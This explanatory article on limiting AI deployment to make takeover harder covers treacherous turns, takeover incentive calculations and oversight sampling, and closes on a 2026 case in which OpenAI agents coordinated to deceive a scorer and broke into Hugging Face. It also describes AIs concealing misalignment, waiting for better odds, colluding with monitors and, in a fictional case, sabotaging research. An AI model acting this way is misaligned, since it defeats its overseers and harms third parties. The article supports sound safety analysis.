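# Limiting AI deployment, copies and infrastructure access to make takeover harder

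## Treacherous turns, early failures and the two thresholds

Deployment limits restrict who can use an artificial intelligence (AI) model, how many copies of it run, what those copies may do and which systems they can reach. Companies and governments have ordinary reasons to impose them, such as preventing misuse by criminals. A more speculative reason is that a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might try to take control away from people. Its chances of success would depend on its abilities and on its affordances, which are the resources and channels through which it can affect the world, such as email or a cloud account.

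Much AI safety research tries to give AIs the right aims or to detect the wrong ones. Deployment limits instead restrict the resources an AI can use, so they could in principle help even when alignment has failed and nobody has noticed.

There are four main kinds of limit. A developer can cap the number of parallel instances, the copies of one model that run at the same time. It can withhold network access and permissions (authorisations to use an affordance in a particular way). Operators of critical systems (those whose failure causes wide harm, such as power grids, payment networks and military commands) can introduce AI more slowly. A developer can also use a staged rollout, releasing a model to successively larger groups and deciding before each step whether to proceed.

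### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry behind these measures its standard form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that good behaviour in testing, which people normally take as evidence of good behaviour later, could be a reliable guide to AI for years and then fail. While an AI is weak, each gain in intelligence makes it safer and more useful, and people come to trust it, but past some point further gains make it more dangerous. He called this reversal the treacherous turn, in which a misaligned AI behaves well while weak and acts on its real aims once it expects to succeed.

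*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) divides the treacherous turn into three stages. At low intelligence, the AI can do only simple tasks, on which its aims do not diverge from human aims. At an intermediate level, it works out that its values differ from what people want, that people would reprogram it or shut it down if they knew, and that it can pretend otherwise. At a high level, it takes control, so nobody can correct it any more, and then pursues the aims it had all along.

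*Treacherous Turn*, a reference entry on the alignment research website Alignment Forum, gives two reasons why an AI's conduct would flip as it becomes stronger. While the AI is weak, it gets more by cooperating and trading than by fighting, but once it is strong enough it can take what it wants by force. It also has reason to look friendly while its operators can switch it off, and loses that reason once it can resist them.

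Bostrom thought an AI's early good behaviour could be genuine. An AI that aims to make its sponsor happy might be helpful at first because it knows no better way, then discover that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. Until it makes that discovery, it has no hidden plan to detect. He also considered an AI that malfunctions in a reassuring way and lets its engineers shut it down, because it expects them to build a successor with similar aims and trust that successor more.

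### The sordid stumble

In his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) conceded that nobody could rule out a treacherous turn, but he thought the risk overrated and saw no particular reason to expect one. He suggested looking for treacherous turns experimentally in AIs well below human intelligence, to learn under what conditions they appear.

Goertzel's positive argument is that values are hard to fake. His *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016) and an essay on the same theme, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), propose that an AI taught human values as it grows towards human-level intelligence will very probably come to hold them. Human values consist of judgements that depend on one another and on culture. An AI that holds them can simply act on them, whereas one that fakes them has to work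 out what a sincere agent would do in every situation, keep track of its own separate aims, and tell more and more lies to avoid contradicting itself. Goertzel compared this with people who live for a long time in a foreign culture and often end up adopting it sincerely.

Goertzel's thesis requires the teaching to be reasonably consistent and thorough, and to take place through real interactions. The AI must also have little computing power beyond what it needs to do as its teachers ask. Much of the argument depends on this limit, because an AI with plenty of spare computing power could keep one set of values while pretending to hold another. Goertzel also allowed that his thesis might hold for some AI designs and fail for others.

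It follows that an AI with bad values should reveal them before it becomes able to deceive people about them. Baum and colleagues named this idea of Goertzel's the "sordid stumble". It is one form of premature failure, in which a misaligned AI shows its aims, or acts on them and fails, before it could succeed. If the failure is visible and could lead people to change course, it is also a warning shot.

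Baum and colleagues tentatively gave the stumble a weight of 0.9 and the treacherous turn 0.1. They reasoned that AIs had already learned complex tasks such as recognising faces but were nowhere near able to outwit people with an elaborate set of lies. That was a fair observation in 2017, but it is now out of date. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) mentions a test in which evaluators had OpenAI's GPT-4 write deceptive messages to a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. Writing a few such messages is far easier than keeping up a false character for months, but the case for the stumble can no longer rest on AIs being unable to lie.

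An older experiment also suggests that AI deception may not begin with clumsy lies that people can catch. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser 2021) describes digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve, which evolved to "play dead" during a test of how fast they replicated and sped up again afterward. They were far simpler than any AI that could keep its lies consistent, and they didn't need that ability because selection produced the behavior. Something similar could happen in training. An AI that is rewarded whenever people rate its news stories as unbiased learns to produce whatever looks unbiased to those people, and it can start doing so while it is still not very capable.

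How often an AI would stumble first therefore remains open. According to the Alignment Forum entry, the answer depends on how common deception is, how complex and fragile human values are, and how much easier it is to train robust abilities than robust alignment. Many tasks reward general capability but few reward having exactly human goals, and to that extent stumbles are less likely.

### Two thresholds

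Bostrom and Goertzel were arguing mostly about the AI, but Baum and colleagues pointed out that whether people detect an AI's deception also depends on how closely they look. Even an unskilled deceiver can succeed if nobody is trying hard to notice. We can therefore define the concealment threshold as the lowest capability at which an AI can hide its misalignment from the oversight in use. A company that reads only its model's final answers sets this threshold low. If it also sets up tempting test situations and studies the model's internal workings, it raises the threshold without changing the model.

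The takeover threshold is the lowest capability at which an AI, given how people have deployed it, would have a good enough chance of success to consider a takeover attempt worthwhile. It resembles the older idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which *On first critical tries in AI alignment* describes as roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying. In the unilateral version, a single AI could do this without help from others. The takeover threshold can be lower than the capability needed for a decisive strategic advantage, because an AI might accept a gamble. The odds it would accept depend on what it stands to lose by waiting or failing.

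This threshold also depends on circumstances. A model that answers questions for ten researchers on a computer with no network connection would have to be far cleverer to take over than if a hundred thousand copies of it ran with administrator rights inside banks and power companies. An administrator who grants a new permission can therefore move a model past the takeover threshold in an afternoon, without retraining it or changing any of its test scores.

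A single scale of capability is good enough for considering which threshold comes first, but it is a simplification. Shevlane and colleagues list nine separate dangerous capabilities, including deception, cyber-offence and long-horizon planning, and a model may be strong in one and weak in another.

### Three possible orders

Suppose AIs reach the concealment threshold before the takeover threshold. The weakest misaligned AIs misbehave visibly, and developers correct them. As capability rises past the concealment threshold, the visible misbehaviour fades. Developers see the model improve with every version, just as they would if their corrections had worked. The AIs continue to appear well behaved until they reach the takeover threshold, when the treacherous turn occurs.

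A lack of detected failures can be misleading. Suppose that of a hundred AI systems, seventy have good aims, twenty have bad aims and hide them poorly, and ten have bad aims and hide them well. Testing catches the twenty. Of the eighty that pass, one in eight is misaligned, and repeating the same tests will not change that fraction. If the twenty became good at hiding their aims, all hundred would pass, and thirty of them would be misaligned. The test results would look better, but the share of misaligned systems among those that passed would have more than doubled. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents got past their developers' restrictions are limited as evidence in the same way, because the known cases are only the ones people noticed.

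If an AI reaches the takeover threshold first, it can take over before it can lie convincingly. This could happen if people had handed it a great deal of power, such as control of critical systems, because it would then need little secrecy. People would see it behave badly as it became more capable, with no reassuring pause, and then openly attempt a takeover. Goertzel's stumble would occur as predicted, but it would help only if people acted on it in time. The danger in this order is that people ignore the warnings, or patch each fault and carry on.

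The third possibility is that both thresholds sit at about the same level. As before, early models misbehave visibly. Then the misbehaviour stops, and almost immediately a model attempts a takeover, because the chance of success is now high enough to make the attempt worthwhile. People therefore have little time to become suspicious of the good behaviour.

### Why the width of the gap matters

Between the two thresholds, a misaligned AI can hide its misalignment but has no good reason to attempt a takeover yet. People who missed the problem at first can still discover it during this period and survive. The period's length is the gap between the thresholds divided by the rate of progress. If capability rises ten points a year on some scale, a gap of forty points lasts four years and a gap of five points lasts six months.

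Progress also comes in steps. If each new model is eight points stronger than the last, a forty-point gap has room for five successive models to study, but a five-point gap may contain none. The developer could then go from a model that visibly misbehaves to one that can take over, without ever having been able to study one that hides its misbehavior but is still too weak to take over.

The time is useful only if people spend it well. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a model which knows it is being evaluated could behave as its evaluators want, so they advise against relying on behaviour alone. They recommend "honeypots" (staged opportunities to misbehave) and mechanistic analysis, the study of a model's internal computations. Better methods raise the concealment threshold, perhaps enough that a model which could hide last year no longer can. This narrows the gap between the thresholds,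 but nothing is lost, because people can detect deception by an AI below the concealment threshold. Deployment limits widen the gap by raising the takeover threshold.

The strictest version of this approach, which Baum and colleagues call confinement, cuts an AI off so that it can hardly affect the outside world. They noted that this isolation may also give the AI less opportunity to learn human values. Goertzel argued for open development partly for this reason, since he expected an AI that engages with many people to be less likely to veer off in a bad direction. Baum and colleagues did not settle whether the benefits of confinement outweigh this drawback, but they suggested that giving the confined AI a large record of human decisions and ethical reflection might reduce it.

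### The 2023 list of deployment variables

Shevlane and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several research institutes, made an early attempt to specify what a developer can restrict. They listed nine variables that affect the risk of a deployment and that a developer could adjust after seeing evaluation results. The list dates from the period just after GPT-4 and is now mainly of historical interest. They did not sort the variables by threshold, but most fall fairly clearly under one or the other.

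| Variable | What it covers | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Numbers of users, of agents running at once, of applications built on the model | Takeover threshold |
| Use restrictions | Bans on certain high-stakes applications | Takeover threshold |
| Generality | One flexible model, or narrower versions for single applications | Capability of the model in use |
| Autonomy | Answering questions or carrying out tasks; length of the chains of action | Takeover threshold |
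| Tool use | Web browsing, telephone calls, running code, robots, lasting memory | Takeover threshold |
| Depth of model access | How much of the model's ability users can reach; whether they can retrain it | Takeover threshold, and capability where users retrain |
| Oversight and moderation | How closely the provider monitors and filters outputs | Concealment threshold |
| Global planning | Whether the model sees many users' interactions at once and can plan across them | Takeover threshold |
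| Adjustments to the model | Releasing a smaller version, or training out dangerous capabilities | Capability of the model in use |

Shevlane and colleagues expected safe deployment to be gradual, with the developer exposing the model to more of the outside world as evidence of its safety builds up. They applied some of the same caution to internal deployment, where a company uses a model it built. For example, a highly capable coding assistant for the company's own engineers might need evaluation before anyone switched it on. They also warned that controlling the nine variables might not be enough, because even a restrictive and scaled-back deployment could pose extreme risk if the model is capable enough and badly enough aligned.

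## How deployment limits raise the takeover threshold

Limiting a model's deployment scale or tool use changes what it can do with its abilities, but not the abilities themselves. In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says an AI's options depend on both its capabilities and its environment. He divides the environment into the local setting where the developer intends the AI to run, such as a company's servers, and the rest of the world. Removing a model's network connection changes its local environment, while a bank that repairs its software changes the wider world and so removes an option for every AI that might attack it.

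Carlsmith also distinguishes oversight from other ways of hardening an environment, comparing oversight to a prison's guards and the other methods to its bars. Most deployment limits are like the bars. For example, an AI without an email account cannot send a manipulative email, whether or not anyone reads its outputs.

Whether a model is above the takeover threshold depends on its environment as well as its capabilities, so the same model can be above it in one deployment and below it in another. Developers can also restrict capabilities, for instance by making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Carlsmith points out that this has limits with a superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at every cognitive task, because such an AI is by definition good at hacking and persuasion. That leaves its environment as the main thing developers can restrict.

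### When an attempt pays

An AI that could attempt a takeover might still decide against it. Carlsmith models the decision as a comparison between the AI's best rogue option (seeking power in ways nobody intended) and its best non-rogue option. His example is an employee who could try to steal from her company by hacking its payment system. Her decision would depend on how much she wants the money, how she feels about hacking and stealing, how likely she is to get away with it, how bad getting caught would be, and how content she is with her job.

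If the AI chooses whichever option has the higher expected value, a short calculation captures most of this. Let S be the value the AI places on a successful takeover, after subtracting anything it dislikes about the steps along the way. Let F be the value of a failed attempt and K the value of continuing to cooperate. An attempt with probability p of success is worth pS + (1 − p)F on average. As long as S is larger than F, this exceeds K whenever p is greater than

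p* = (K − F) / (S − F)

which is the break-even chance of success.

Suppose, for illustration, that S is 100, F is 0 and K is 20. Then p* is 0.2, so the AI attempts a takeover only if it thinks its chance of success is above 20%. Under broad deployment, with many copies and wide permissions, suppose it puts that chance at 30%. An attempt is worth 30 to it and cooperation is worth 20, so it makes the attempt. Under tight limits, the same AI puts its chance at 5%, so an attempt is worth only 5 and it keeps cooperating. The limits prevent the attempt without changing the AI's aims or abilities, even though a takeover is still possible.

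Many arguments about AI risk leave out the chance of failure. Carlsmith thinks this is because they concentrate on a superintelligence that could take over very easily and in many different ways. If success is almost certain, even a slight preference for ruling the world over cooperating is enough to motivate a takeover. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) explicitly assumes that confrontation always succeeds, to keep its model simple. In that model, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) risks shutdown if it carries on as normal and incurs a one-time penalty if it confronts people. The model therefore can't represent the effect of limits that reduce the AGI's chance of winning.

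*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues more generally that a misaligned AGI should not be expected to try to disempower humanity if the expected costs to the AI exceed the expected benefits. Limits matter most when the two are fairly close, because a modest fall in the AI's chance of success can then change its decision.

### What the AI stands to lose

The worked example depends heavily on K, and 20 may be too high. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from Forethought, an organisation that researches advanced AI, argues that a misaligned AI would at present have little to lose by rebelling. Suppose it wants to make paperclips. If it starts making them without first escaping human control, people will quickly modify it or shut it down, so cooperation gets it barely more paperclips than a failed rebellion would. K is then only just above F, the break-even chance is close to zero, and a 5% chance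 of success is enough to make rebellion worthwhile.

Tight limits can also lower K, because an AI that spends its time in a locked-down system may get less of what it wants from cooperating. Carlsmith remarks that agents often have the strongest incentives to seek power destructively when their cooperative options are most oppressive. The table keeps S at 100 and F at 0 and shows what happens at different invented values of K.

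| Value of cooperating (K) | Break-even chance | Broad deployment, 30% chance | Tight limits, 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40% | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 20 | 20% | Attempts takeover | Cooperates |
| 4 | 4% | Attempts takeover | Attempts takeover |

If limits cut the AI's chance of a successful takeover from 30% to 5% but also cut K from 20 to 4, they fail to deter the AI from trying. They still make the attempt one-sixth as likely to succeed.

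Paying AIs to cooperate would raise K. If an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and is risk-neutral, meaning that it values twice the resources twice as much, Forethought calculates that people would have to offer it more than half the universe. Forethought therefore proposes training AIs to be risk-averse, so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. In its main example, the utility of w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w), which never rises above 1, so a 50% chance of a successful rebellion is worth at most 0.5 to the AI.

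Suppose this AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. A promise of x dollars is then worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) to it, which passes 0.5 when x is about $394. At a 10% annual discount rate, that is equivalent to a steady income of roughly ten cents a day.

The AI's trust that people will pay matters more here than the amount. If it thought people were less likely to pay than it was to win, no payment would be large enough. Limits and payments therefore reinforce each other. If limits cut its chance of winning to 5%, by the same formula it would accept about $70 even if it thought it had only a 10% chance of being paid. Forethought acknowledges that current training methods are imprecise and that developers could at best approximate such preferences.

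### From a higher threshold to extra time

In any given deployment, an AI's chance of taking over should rise with its capability. The takeover threshold is the level of capability at which that chance is high enough to make an attempt worthwhile for the AI. Tight deployment limits lower the chance at each level of capability, which raises the threshold. Suppose, as an illustration, that limits raise the threshold by 5 points on a capability index and that the best models gain 15 points a year. The models would then reach the threshold four months later than they would without the limits. If they gained 30 points a year, the delay would be two months.

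No published work appears to measure how far any deployment limit moves the takeover threshold. Nobody can safely find the threshold by giving AIs real opportunities to take over until one succeeds. Mathematical models cannot yet substitute for such a measurement. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, by the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, models whether people stay in control as AI advances. Several of the model's parameters are so uncertain that EleutherAI advises against reading it as a prediction of any particular path and recommends using it to find out which uncertainties would reverse the outcome.

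Parts of the problem are easier to measure. Carlsmith recommends stress-testing, in which a red team (people or AIs playing the attacker) tries to defeat a set of restrictions. If an AI would need five steps to escape from a company's servers, the red team can attempt each step separately, in a setting where success doesn't let anything out.

Suppose the red team succeeds at each step 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, an AI of the same ability would complete all five about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If limits reduce success at each step to 55%, that falls to about 5%. These figures are invented too, but they show how several mediocre restrictions along one route can combine into a strong one. The steps may not be independent, though, since whatever gets an AI past one restriction may help it with the next. Carlsmith also warns that a red team as capable as the AI could still miss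 a route that the AI would find.

### The sweet spot

Four extra months help little unless people can use them, and much of Carlsmith's hope depends on using AIs to do alignment research, strengthen computer security and help monitor more powerful AIs. He describes a "sweet spot" of AIs that cannot disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place, but can radically improve humanity's ability to handle the problem. He thinks restricting the environment of AIs with roughly human ability might keep them in this range.

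The sweet spot is the range of capability that starts where AIs become useful enough and ends at about the takeover threshold. Deployment limits extend this range by raising the takeover threshold, but they may also shorten it by raising the capability needed for useful work. Ten copies with no network access will get less research done than ten thousand copies that can run experiments, so each copy may have to be more capable before the work is useful enough. If limits raised the takeover threshold by 5 points but the capability needed for useful work by 6, the sweet spot would shrink.

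An AI too weak to take over may still do dishonest work. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a fictional AI, CoCo-Q, that has fully automated software engineering at a leading AI company by March 2028. CoCo-Q is misaligned, but it knows it has no reasonable chance of overpowering the company, let alone humanity. Most of the time it does what people ask. Occasionally it sabotages research on alignment and on the internal workings of models, partly because such research could expose it and partly because people find the results hard to check. The limits on CoCo-Q prevent a takeover and give people more time for safety research, but its sabotage undermines that research.

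Research by AIs could also go wrong without any sabotage. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training AIs to do research favours human approval more strongly than human research careers do, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones human reviewers miss. Some may be unlike any mistake a person would make. AIs that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people. They may produce so many results that reviewers lose track of how the results depend on each other.

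These problems weaken the case for limits but don't defeat it. AIs can do some useful safety work that people can check, such as finding and demonstrating a security flaw. But a developer that counts the extra months as progress on alignment needs a separate reason to trust the research.

### Global vulnerability

Carlsmith worries about scenarios beyond a single all-powerful AI. He calls an AI's option to go rogue dangerous if it has a non-trivial chance of success. Humanity is in a "global vulnerability condition", in his terms, once AIs would have dangerous options for disempowering everyone unless people actively restricted them. From then on, people stay in power only because their restrictions work, the AIs choose not to seek power, or some combination of the two.

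Deployment limits cannot end this condition, because it is defined by what would happen without them. They can keep it from becoming what Carlsmith calls vulnerability to motivations, in which people accept that an AI has dangerous options and count on it not wanting to use them. The limits in the worked example do not quite prevent this. They leave a nontrivial one-in-twenty chance that the AI could take control of the world if it tried, and it declines to try only because it values cooperation at 20. Anyone relying on those limits is also relying on the AI's preferences, which they may not know.

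Several AIs can also create a global vulnerability that none could create alone. They might coordinate, as when an AI assigned to check another AI's work approves something it should have blocked. They might also act separately. Carlsmith imagines that company A's AI goes rogue, people ask company B's AI to help stop it, and company B's AI then goes rogue for its own reasons. Copies of a single model are especially likely to share the same faults, although each copy might want power only for itself.

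Carlsmith expects the current course of AI development to lead to some kind of global vulnerability. He is more hopeful about avoiding a single AI that dominates everyone, but that hope depends on other powerful AIs keeping any one AI in check. Those AIs would also be dangerous if they turned against people.

### Strategies that nobody foresaw

A developer has to estimate an AI's chance of success and could be badly wrong. Carlsmith considers this the central challenge for restricting what advanced AIs can do. An AI might use a strategy that people could never have devised, and so could not block in advance, or one that they fail to recognise as dangerous even while it is under way. If a developer puts the AI's chance at 5%, but the AI has noticed a route that gives it 40%, the AI will base its decision on the 40%. Bostrom wrote of confining a superintelligence that "sooner or later, it will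 out", and many alignment researchers have distrusted confinement for the same reason.

An overseer who could recognise every bad action might still fail to check the bad ones. Suppose a company checks a random tenth of an AI's actions, and the AI's plan needs only three. The chance that the company checks none of the three is 0.9³, or about 73%. The AI might also act so fast that a reviewer finds the problem only after the damage is done. If other AIs do the reviewing, they might deliberately let bad actions through.

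One advantage of limits over oversight is that they can block plans no one has thought of. An AI that cannot reach a power grid cannot carry out any plan that requires reaching it, including plans humans could not imagine. But this works only if developers are right that the AI cannot reach the grid, and they may overlook an indirect route, such as a person the AI could persuade to help.

Carlsmith responds to the objection by relying on restrictions mainly for earlier, weaker AIs, whose strategies are more limited. If people can detect every strategy available to such an AI, they don't have to worry about it using superhuman ones, although they still have to check enough of its actions in time. Detection is also easier than prediction, because an overseer only has to recognise the plan the AI tries, while someone securing a system in advance has to think of every plan it might try. Carlsmith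 admits that an AI's abilities will probably be uneven, so one that is about as capable as a person overall could be far better than any person at some part of a takeover.

He is much less hopeful about restricting a superintelligence. He thinks doing so robustly would require help from AIs that are better than people at the relevant tasks and that people already have good reason to trust. Using AIs of doubtful loyalty would be "extremely dicey", since they could collude with the AI they are supposed to watch. Restrictions could still make a takeover attempt less attractive, but he treats heavy reliance on them as temporary, until people have a mature science of shaping AI motivations.

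With that reply, the argument still holds up to some level of AI capability but largely fails above it. Nobody knows where that level is. A developer could build an AI that exceeds it without noticing, because limits that no longer work look the same as limits that do until an AI gets past them.

### An AI that waits

If limits work as the calculation predicts, a misaligned AI that judges its chances accurately cooperates and does nothing people would notice until a stronger model or a looser deployment offers better odds. In Redwood Research's story, CoCo-Q finds several security flaws in its data centre, but none is promising enough to justify the risk of discovery. The restrictions hold and it never attempts a takeover, but people learn nothing about its aims. Company leaders and governments have seen no major incident, so they are unconvinced by calls for a slowdown. In December 2028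 the company deploys a successor, CoCo-R, which is also misaligned and can do all AI research and development by itself, and a takeover eventually follows.

The incentive calculation can account for this kind of patience because K covers everything an AI expects from cooperating now, including the chance of a better opportunity later. Suppose ordinary cooperation is worth 2 to the AI. The AI also thinks it has a 30% chance of still existing with the same aims when a later opportunity comes, and that it would then have a 60% chance of success. With S at 100, the later opportunity is worth 0.3 × 0.6 × 100 = 18. K is then 20, as in the original example, so the AI with a 5% chance waits.

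However, waiting is risky for the AI. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that further training might replace the AI's goal with a different one. People might hardly care which of two strange goals an AI has, but for the AI the change would be a catastrophe. Its developers might also abandon the model. If the AI in the example thought it had only a one-in-thirty chance of surviving with its aims intact, the later opportunity would be worth 2 and K would fall to 4. A 5% chance would then be enough, and the AI would act now.

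Redwood Research also argues that early misaligned AIs should not expect much from waiting, because more capable successors will probably make them obsolete. An early AI would benefit from a successor's takeover only if the successor won and then furthered the early AI's goals, and two misaligned AIs may well want different things. The early AI could secretly try to shape its successor's aims, but its developers had already failed at that kind of task while working openly and with more feedback.

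The objection therefore holds only for AIs that lose little by waiting. Under tight limits, some misaligned AIs would take a poor chance now over a worse one later, and most of them would fail. Relying on these attempts to discover misalignment is dangerous, because even at a 5% chance of success, some would succeed. If an AI does wait, limits alone won't show that it is misaligned, and unused capability may accumulate (an overhang).

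People can look for misalignment during that time without waiting for an incident. Redwood Research suggests offering early misaligned AIs a deal, in which they reveal their misalignment, stop sabotaging research and report the security flaws they know about. In return, the company would donate to a foundation that represents the AI's interests, since an AI cannot sign an enforceable contract. Most of the money would probably stay invested until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had honored the deal. An AI with almost no chance of taking over has few good alternatives to such a deal, and limits that reduce its chances further should make the deal more attractive.

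But the AI would have to believe the offer, and Redwood Research regards this as the main obstacle. Shevlane and colleagues recommended testing AIs with honeypots, which could make the problem worse, since an AI that has met many staged opportunities has reason to suspect that a genuine offer is another test. Carlsmith suggests setting up a special channel for communicating with AIs and never using it to lie to them.

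## Limits on the number of copies running at once

Training a model is expensive, but running another copy costs comparatively little, and a company can go from ten parallel instances to ten thousand in a day. The group may manage things that one copy could not, even though no single copy becomes more capable. If numbers do make up for ability, a cap on copies could raise the level of ability a model would need to take over.

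### What numbers add

More copies can make more attempts to get past a restriction. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n copies succeeds is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 11% for 120 copies and 70% for 1,200. If the copy that succeeds can tell the others how, they can all get past the restriction.

That calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. Suppose each attempt also has a 1% chance of alerting people, who then stop every copy. An attempt is now ten times as likely to raise the alarm as to succeed, so the chance that one succeeds before the alarm is raised never exceeds about 9%, however many copies try. This limit holds only if people can react between attempts. If a thousand copies all acted in the same minute, the chance of success could be higher.

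Copies can also divide up a job and finish it sooner. Suppose a project takes one copy 100 days, 20 of which are spent on steps that must be done in order. Eighty copies could do the other 80 days' work in one day and finish the project in 21 days. Adding more copies could save at most one more day, but making each copy run faster would shorten the whole project.

Running more copies doesn't help with a task on which no copy has any chance. A thousand chess beginners voting on each move will lose to a grandmaster, because none of them can find the moves that matter or recognise a good one when it is proposed. Groups of weaker agents do best where the work splits into parts, or where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. A takeover would probably involve tasks of every kind. A cap on copies should therefore matter most for models fairly close to the takeover threshold, and hardly at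 all for a model that could take over with a single copy.

### How many copies could run

The best-known estimate is Holden Karnofsky's, from his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on the blog Cold Takes. He wanted to show that AIs no cleverer than people could still defeat humanity by outnumbering it. He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computing power used for training could instead supply

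10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁸ copy-years

or roughly 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky put at 5 billion.

The number of copies that could run at once depends on how quickly the developer trained the model. Hardware that took a year to train it could run about 300 million copies. Hardware that took 100 days would be 3.65 times as fast, so it could run more than a billion.

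Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, using its figures for an AI that arrives fairly early, around 2036. His figure for running the AI is a tenth of the report's central estimate, although he says using the central figures for both training and running would give even more copies.

The main objection to this estimate is that reasoning models, which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, can use far more computing power per task. If human-level work needed a thousand times as much computing power per copy as Karnofsky assumed, his 300 million copies would shrink to 300,000, and the first human-level AIs might be too few to overwhelm people by numbers alone. But the owner of the hardware would still have the same total computing power, and might be able to use it to run a few AIs that are much better than people. The cost of running AI at a given level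 of ability is also falling quickly, so any shortage of copies may be brief.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects that the resources used to train what he calls powerful AI could run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this matches the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. According to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* series, the memory shipped with AI chips worldwide through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents running at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models.

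Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI could already run tens of millions of "digital workers", but only on a narrow set of tasks. They compared the amount of text that AIs process in a day with the amount a person effectively processes by reading, thinking and writing. Each digital worker therefore represents one person's daily amount of text, and may lack most of the skills of a human employee.

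Karnofsky did not think that running only a few copies would make people safe. If people limited AI to a small share of the world's computing power, the rest would be available to any AI that escaped. It could make a few copies of itself, earn money, rent servers and make more copies. He quoted the researcher Carl Shulman, who described such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A cap on copies therefore depends on other limits that stop an AI from reaching hardware outside the cap.

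### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It is the best-documented case of a large group of AI agents working together against their developer's wishes. After six days at OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the break-in for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI published its own technical report on it.

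The precursors began in May. During training, OpenAI had accidentally given some agents tasks that required files they could not reach, and agents began leaving each other notes asking for help. In late June, agents gained administrator-level control of an internal service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the on-call staff advised that the tests did not need to stop. The agents overloaded the service, and it failed on July 4. OpenAI then replaced it, which erased the agents' messages, and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. The leaders of incident response did not yet understand that agents were communicating, or why that mattered.

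The new tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work in isolation, and gave some enough budget to run for days. It ran them without its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible.

Late on July 8, an agent stuck on one of the impossible tasks started a message board and asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The group soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but the agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so they could have submitted their answers and got full marks. Instead, they spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

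On July 9 an agent with the same task as the board's founder, but a much larger budget, took over much of the organising. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. Other agents recruited those that had almost used up their budgets, pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but produce useful information for everyone else.

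Early on July 11, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent confirmed the result and posted it on the board, and hundreds dropped their other projects to join in. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours took part. By the next morning, the agents had spread through much more of the company's infrastructure. They obtained some internal data and four private code repositories.

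At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that investigators had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. On July 16 it disclosed the break-in without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until July 19. It linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, made an announcement on July 21, and by July 25 had stopped all training and use of the internal research model behind most of the attack.

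About 1,200 agents used the board and together sent over 70,000 messages and files. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) lists 17,600 agent actions. That can only be part of what the agents did, since they sent about four times as many messages and files.

The agents' written reasoning suggests that their aim was much narrower than gaining power. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, which supports Wijk and colleagues' conclusion.

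Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). But the later investigation found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined it because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation adds that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

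### What a cap would have changed

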